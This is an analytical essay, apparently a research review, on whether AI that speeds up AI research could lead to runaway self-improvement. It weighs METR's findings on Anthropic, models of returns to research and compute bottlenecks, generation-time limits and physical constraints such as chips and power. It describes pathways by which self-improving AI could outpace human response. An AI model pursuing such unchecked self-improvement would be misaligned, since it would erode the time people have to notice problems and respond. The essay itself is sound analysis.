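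The scores also cover a narrow kind of work. Salvaggio notes that they come from tasks a computer can check automatically, and developers also train models to do well on such tasks. In another study that year, AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but did badly at the research. They ignored feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed.

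### How much help a doubling takes

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling what researchers can do, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The estimate has three stages:

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI.
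2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so the labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or roughly 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster. After several months at the new pace, the necessary increase might be about 10 times.

Cotra describes this last figure as each researcher getting ten days of work done in a day. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times, though people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

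If Cotra is right, about ten times as much labour produces only twice the progress, because computing power for experiments has not grown to match and ideas are getting harder to find.

### The case for diminishing returns

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects these losses to prevent runaway self-improvement in AI. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects it to progress very fast compared with nearly any other technology, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The estimate draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures of 9% and 15% imply a much smaller gap, so the results evidently depend heavily on the data put into the model.

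Naam argues that maintaining the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to keep up. Cotra agrees that AI's help has to keep growing for the pace to hold, but they disagree about whether it will grow fast enough. Naam also wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment came out less than six weeks later and makes that claim out of date, at least for Anthropic's models. Naam had allowed for being wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

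In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) looks at how companies build models and argues that friction weakens the loop at every stage. As companies apply more agents and computing power to a problem, more of the work is duplicated, which corresponds to a low λ. Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, which corresponds to a high β. Allen's evidence included a fall in patents per person since the late nineteenth century, but this is weak support because a patent for a better paper clip counts as much as one for the transistor.

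More specifically, Lambert argues that research is hard to reduce to a single score. An agent can repeatedly adjust a model to predict text slightly better, but users may not find the result more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance, particularly without making the model worse at other things. This fits Salvaggio's report of agents that were good at engineering but poor at research.

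Lambert wrote before METR's assessment and expected progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. As the chess example shows, such a forecast needs to specify the scale on which progress is measured. A capability index that rises 15 points a year is growing linearly, but if each point requires a fixed percentage more effective compute, then effective compute is growing exponentially.

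### What one doubling implies

Progress can double in speed because *k* rises, which makes the whole process faster, or because *r* is above 1, which makes it keep accelerating. Suppose *r* is 0.75 and a new tool suddenly doubles *k* from 1 to 2. At time 4, *A* reaches 81 instead of 16. But the percentage growth rate still declines as ideas run out, and by time 2 it is back to where it was before the doubling. Someone who measured the growth rate just after the tool arrived would see that it had doubled and could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion.

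Anthropic's scores do not clearly separate these cases. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models' scores alone would fit a single jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. Unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. If so, part of the apparent doubling came from one unusually good generation of models and would not repeat.

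Unless the published scores are badly misleading, AI's help more than offset the growing difficulty of research at Anthropic over that year. If the faster pace continues for several years without faster growth in staff or computing power, AI's contribution must be growing too, as Cotra argues. Sustaining the doubled pace would therefore be better evidence that the loop is strengthening than the first measurement of that pace.

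It would still fall short of a self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's computing power and staff were growing throughout. Cunningham and colleagues' proposed test is whether progress would speed up if both stayed fixed. Cotra points out that extrapolating the recent acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, but the extrapolation assumes that each speed-up causes another. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge how thoroughly METR was able to look for them.

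Growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date.

Progress also doesn't have to keep accelerating to be important. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed never rose again, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Ord thinks that could be dangerously fast, since people would have a tenth of the time to notice problems and respond to them.

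## Can scarce computing power, slow experiments and factories hold progress back?

Cotra estimates that Anthropic needed about ten times as much research labour to double its pace of progress, partly because its computing power for experiments had not grown to match. AI can keep adding labour, so the outcome depends on how much progress that labour can produce while chips, experiments and factories stay scarce. These shortages could rule out the fastest scenarios and slow a self-upgrading system considerably, but most would not stop it permanently.

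### When one input cannot replace another

Two inputs are substitutes if having plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. Butter and margarine are substitutes for most cooks. Buses and drivers are complements, because a hundred drivers sharing one bus can carry hardly more passengers than three or four can.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily a company changes its mix of inputs when their relative prices change. Suppose researchers become 10% more expensive relative to computing power. A company with an elasticity of 2 would raise its ratio of computing power to researchers by about 20%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would raise the ratio by only about 5%, because it can't easily replace researchers with computing power.

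Now suppose that AI multiplies a company's research labour a hundredfold while its computing power stays fixed. The usual formula for the speed of research, with equal weight on both inputs, is

speed = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where *K* is computing power and *L* is labour. Both start at 1, and so does the speed. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*.)

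| Elasticity σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is 1 or more, extra labour always helps. If it is below 1, adding researchers speeds up progress only up to a limit, unless computing power also grows.

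Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates from the wider economy imply a maximum pace of progress between about 2 and 100 times today's. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing and argued that a bottleneck this strong would end a software-only explosion before efficiency rose tenfold.

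The ceiling also depends on how much weight computing power has in research. If that weight is two-thirds instead of half, the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8. A forecast therefore needs both the elasticity and the weight, and neither is known well for AI.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, these companies used far more of it per researcher, so the two are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

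Researchers may need large experiments rather than just computing power. Suppose the price of computing halves while the largest training run grows tenfold. An experiment a tenth the size of that run then costs five times as much as before. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. That makes sense if they had no good replacement for large experiments. This version of the model gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in economic theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless large experiments increase too.

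The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate from Epoch AI that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing that year for final training runs and 90% for experiments, which would make the ratio nine instead of a third. Using the wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run.

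Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, growth can explode only if better algorithms make further ideas *easier* to find. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also call the evidence on computing power mixed. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

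An elasticity of exactly 1 would remove the ceiling, but limited computing power would still slow progress considerably. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give computing power a weight of about two-thirds. Doubling labour alone then multiplies research output by the cube root of 2, an increase of only 26%, and the returns to research fall to about a third of their usual value. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for those returns in three areas of AI. A third of that is about 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1 for accelerating growth.

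Tadepalli's roughly even odds of a lasting acceleration do not include this effect. The model uses all its computing power to run automated researchers and none for their experiments. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need would probably lower the odds.

Companies could measure the elasticity directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice both.

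### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought thinks the elasticity is higher in AI research than in a factory, most likely between 0.83 and 1. One reason, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory, is that AI researchers can reduce the computing power their experiments need. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

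A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that efficiency gains do not increase the number of such experiments. Forethought replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's stock of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a partial one, since companies also hired many more researchers over the same period, and progress might have been faster still with more large experiments. Some software improvements also help large models much more than small ones, so tests on small models could miss them.

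Better researchers can also choose experiments more carefully and stop failing ones early. The manufacturing estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster thinkers. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that researchers' quality matters a great deal even with the same computers.

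Forethought's broadest argument is that there are many routes to better AI and only one has to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers might rely on small experiments, improve the software tools around a finished model, or have models generate their own training data. The argument works only if some route needs little computing power and can still improve AI far enough. Ord doubts that the route needing the least computing power can do this. An agent could rewrite its surrounding tools within seconds, but the gains would probably run out quickly without changes to the model itself.

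The formula shows when the disagreement would begin to matter:

| Increase in labour, with computing power fixed | Speed if σ = 0.83 | Speed if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 20 | 316 |

A company that had multiplied its research labour a hundredfold could hardly tell from its progress which column applied to it. The factory estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so Forethought calls applying them to a 100,000-fold change "truly heroic" extrapolation. Forethought's own range has the same problem, as it rests partly on conversations with AI researchers about what unlimited labour could achieve.

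Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow by five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. The simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also hold hardware fixed. They suggest that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as before and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major change of paradigm. So even researchers who take an explosion seriously expect fixed hardware to limit its speed to some extent.

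### Weak links in the wider economy

More hardware has to come from the physical economy, where bottlenecks are easier to find. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can do an enormous calculation in an instant, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth doing.

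Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". For example, software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is one-half, an unlimited supply of free software would make the country only about 2% richer, because all the other work would still have to be done.

Jones and Tonetti (*Past Automation and Future A.I*, 2026) tested this idea on the history of American productivity. They found that machines had improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers had. But most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks rather than making them better at old ones. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with all the later improvements to machines.

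In their simulations of the future, if AI continues the general pattern of automation since 1950, economic growth speeds up for at least 50 years but still reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite in the model around 2060. Even this extreme case takes more than thirty years because growth explodes only after machines take over the last weak links.

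The results are preliminary. To get the historical data behind them, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks each industry had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the model assumes a fixed set of tasks. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because a more general AI would automate tasks sooner. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways to do an old task, as when farmers replaced the ox and plough with a tractor, but a business can sometimes drop a task altogether. An online shop, for example, doesn't need anyone at a till. Past bottlenecks become a less reliable guide to future ones the more often this happens.

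For a self-upgrading system, the weak-links argument applies more strongly to chip production than to software. A company can improve an algorithm with its existing computers and electricity. Making more chips requires mines, chemicals, precision machines and construction crews, and a shortage of any of them can delay the rest.

### How long each round takes

Ord argues that generation time, the time for one round of the improvement loop, determines whether growth could become infinite by a finite date. Economists' growth equations treat improvement as continuous, but someone has to finish a better system before it can help build the next one.

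Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity by a finite date only if both the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time and the total gain grows without limit.

Rounds of upgrading can keep getting shorter, shrinking towards zero, and still add up to an unlimited amount of time. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a thousand rounds take about 7.5 years, a million take about 14, and the total keeps growing without limit. The total is finite if the rounds shrink faster. If they take 1 year, then 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, even infinitely many rounds take only about 1.64 years.

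A system cannot reach infinite capability in finite time if its rounds of improvement shorten too slowly, however much it gains in each one. Ord gives the example of a system that multiplies its capability by an ever larger factor each round, while its rounds shrink as 1/*n*. Its capability stays finite at every date. He compares it with a second system that adds only 1/*n* to its capability in round *n*, but whose rounds shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01. This system does reach infinite capability in finite time, though its growth is hardly explosive in the ordinary sense, because the whole process takes about a century if the first round takes a year.

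The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave a simpler example in 1985. AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last: two years, then one year, then six months and so on. These intervals add up to four years, as they do in Chalmers's example of ever-faster designers.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers have to manufacture and test each new chip.

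| Doublings | Increase in speed | Years with no minimum | Years with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16-fold | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 3.875 | 4 |
| 9 | 512-fold | 3.99 | 5 |
| 30 | about a billionfold | just under 4 | 10.25 |

With no minimum, growth reaches a billionfold increase about a tenth of a second before the four years are up. With the minimum, growth settles at 16-fold a year. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but people would have more than six years between a 32-fold increase and a billionfold one.

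A minimum generation time limits the speed of progress only if the gain in each generation is also limited. If a system squared its capability every three months, starting from 2, it would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion in fifteen months. Ord's theorem rules out infinite growth but still allows growth far too fast for anyone to follow. Ord finds it more plausible that each generation would improve capability by a similar percentage, which leads to steady growth once generations cannot get any shorter.

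Because so much depends on this number, Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

### Software, chips and factories

Davidson and colleagues divide the improvement loop into three. AI can write better software for AI, design better chips, or run the factories that make more chips. (Their chip-design loop includes research on the machines that manufacture chips.)

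| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it would accelerate by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model; as little as a day for some later refinements | about 50% |
| Chip design | many months to adapt factories and produce the new chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 80% |

The chances are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles. By these estimates, the fastest loop is the most likely to stall. Chip production is slow but more dependable, because robots that could build everything they needed could also build more robots. Doubling the number of robots would about double output, unless raw materials became scarce, and any improvement to the robots would raise output further.

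A stall in software could therefore be temporary. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software very rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows. Better chips and more factories later set off another acceleration, which starts slowly but eventually becomes extremely fast. They estimate a 75% chance that software and chip design together would sustain an acceleration, and a 90% chance that all three loops together would.

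The delays could also shrink. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can improve one model repeatedly instead of training a new one from scratch, and that more efficient training reaches a given level of ability sooner. Nobody knows how far such methods can go. For factories, Davidson and colleagues mention fruit flies, which in ideal conditions could double their number, and therefore their total brain tissue, in about a day. They concede that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, so a self-copying machine with useful computing power might take longer. Still, the example shows that complex computing machinery can physically reproduce in days, hundreds of times faster than people can build a chip factory.

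Some experiments depend on processes that AI cannot speed up. An AI agent can test a change to a program almost at once, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells or animals to respond. Chan and colleagues expect AI's progress in fields like biology to depend more on slow, noisy and expensive feedback. A system might therefore become vastly better at programming long before it became much better at medicine.

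### Two models of the whole loop

In a 2026 model by Cunningham and colleagues, a bottleneck anywhere in the loop of AI improving AI can change the outcome. The model assigns a strength to each influence in the loop and multiplies the strengths. Suppose that algorithms 1% more efficient make AI 2% more capable, and that AI 1% more capable finds new improvements 0.4% faster. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Earlier discoveries also affect the search for new ones. If this effect adds 0.5, the total is 1.3, and progress accelerates because the total is above 1. If a shortage of computing power for experiments then halves the 0.4 to 0.2, the loop's strength falls to 0.4 and the total to 0.9, so the acceleration fades.

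The strengths can change during the process. Suppose training a model involves two calculations that need the same amount of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that one to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect these because AI helps most with work that it can check easily, such as making existing code faster, and less with work such as designing a new architecture.

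In their model, more capable AI also earns revenue that pays for more chips and data, which improve the AI further. This can relieve a shortage that would otherwise end self-improvement, but only as fast as sales and construction allow.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number like the *k* of a nuclear reactor:

*R* = χ × *a* / *h*.

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of this benefit that survives testing and deployment, and *h* is how much harder the improvement makes the next one. Suppose an improvement could make research 4% more productive, half the benefit survives, and the next improvement becomes 1.5% harder. Then *R* is 0.5 × 4 / 1.5, or about 1.3, and small gains build on each other. If the AI were just as capable but slow testing meant only a quarter of the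 benefit survived, *R* would be about 0.7 and the gains would die away.

In this model, more staff and chips speed up progress but don't necessarily change *R*. The length of a round then limits how fast gains can multiply. If *R* is 2 and a round takes six months, an extra gain can at most double every six months, however much research the company does.

Burtsev ran scenarios with a six-month round and different values of *a* to calculate the time to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning competence across many kinds of task, and to superintelligence.

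| Strength of feedback *a* | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24 years to fit surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050, and placed the two thresholds at 50% and 80% of the way to an assumed limit. Feedback changes the later stage far more than the earlier one, so scenarios in which AGI arrives at only modestly different times could differ enormously in what happens next. *R* also falls in every scenario as the system approaches the limit, because improvements become harder to find.

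Gains that would die out inside one company can also continue if companies build on each other's discoveries. If each of two companies has an *R* of 0.7 from its own work and another 0.5 from the other's discoveries, the combined *R* is 1.2. A bottleneck inside one company may therefore matter less where ideas spread freely.

### Chips, power and money

Burtsev's scenarios for physical shortages assume that computing capacity grows by about 25% a year, but it currently grows much faster. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues used an earlier Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold annual growth for the total stock.

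Steady growth in computing power can keep software improving even if software cannot sustain its own improvement. In the growth equation for AI research, returns of 0.5 make progress fade when computing power is fixed. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, software efficiency eventually grows 2.5-fold a year too. Effective compute would then grow at a constant rate of about sixfold a year for as long as computing power kept growing that fast.

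Supplying computing power takes a great deal of electricity and money. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune. That is up to about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

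Spending cannot rise by 80% a year for long. Four more years at that rate would take it to almost $8 trillion, about a quarter of the current US economy. Cunningham and colleagues call this danger running out of GDP. AI could avoid it by making the economy grow fast enough to pay for the chips, but the weak-links argument is a reason to doubt this would happen quickly.

Local opposition is already slowing data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, which is small compared with planned spending, but opposition could grow as the projects do.

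### Delay, speed and level

Some of these constraints would only delay a self-upgrading system's progress, some would limit its pace, and some would limit how far it could go.

| Constraint | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Time to build chip factories and power stations | delay |
| Work that AI cannot do yet | delay, until AI can do it |
| Minimum time for a round, with limited gains in each | limit on speed |
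| A fixed stock of chips, with an elasticity below 1 | limit on speed |
| Experiments that depend on slow physical processes | limit on speed in the fields that need them |
| Limits of silicon chips or neural networks | limit on level, until someone finds a better technology |
| Finite energy and the best possible algorithms | permanent limit on level |

A fixed stock of chips limits how fast research can go, but research continues once it reaches that speed. Suppose a system at that speed adds 1 unit of capability a year. Its capability grows by 10% a year when it is at 10 units and by 1% when it is at 100. The percentage keeps falling, but improvement doesn't have to stop at any particular level.

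A limit on how fast a system improves can still affect how far it gets in practice. A system that improves by 1% a year takes about 230 years to become ten times better. The company that owns it might stop paying for research long before then, even though no law of physics prevents further improvement.
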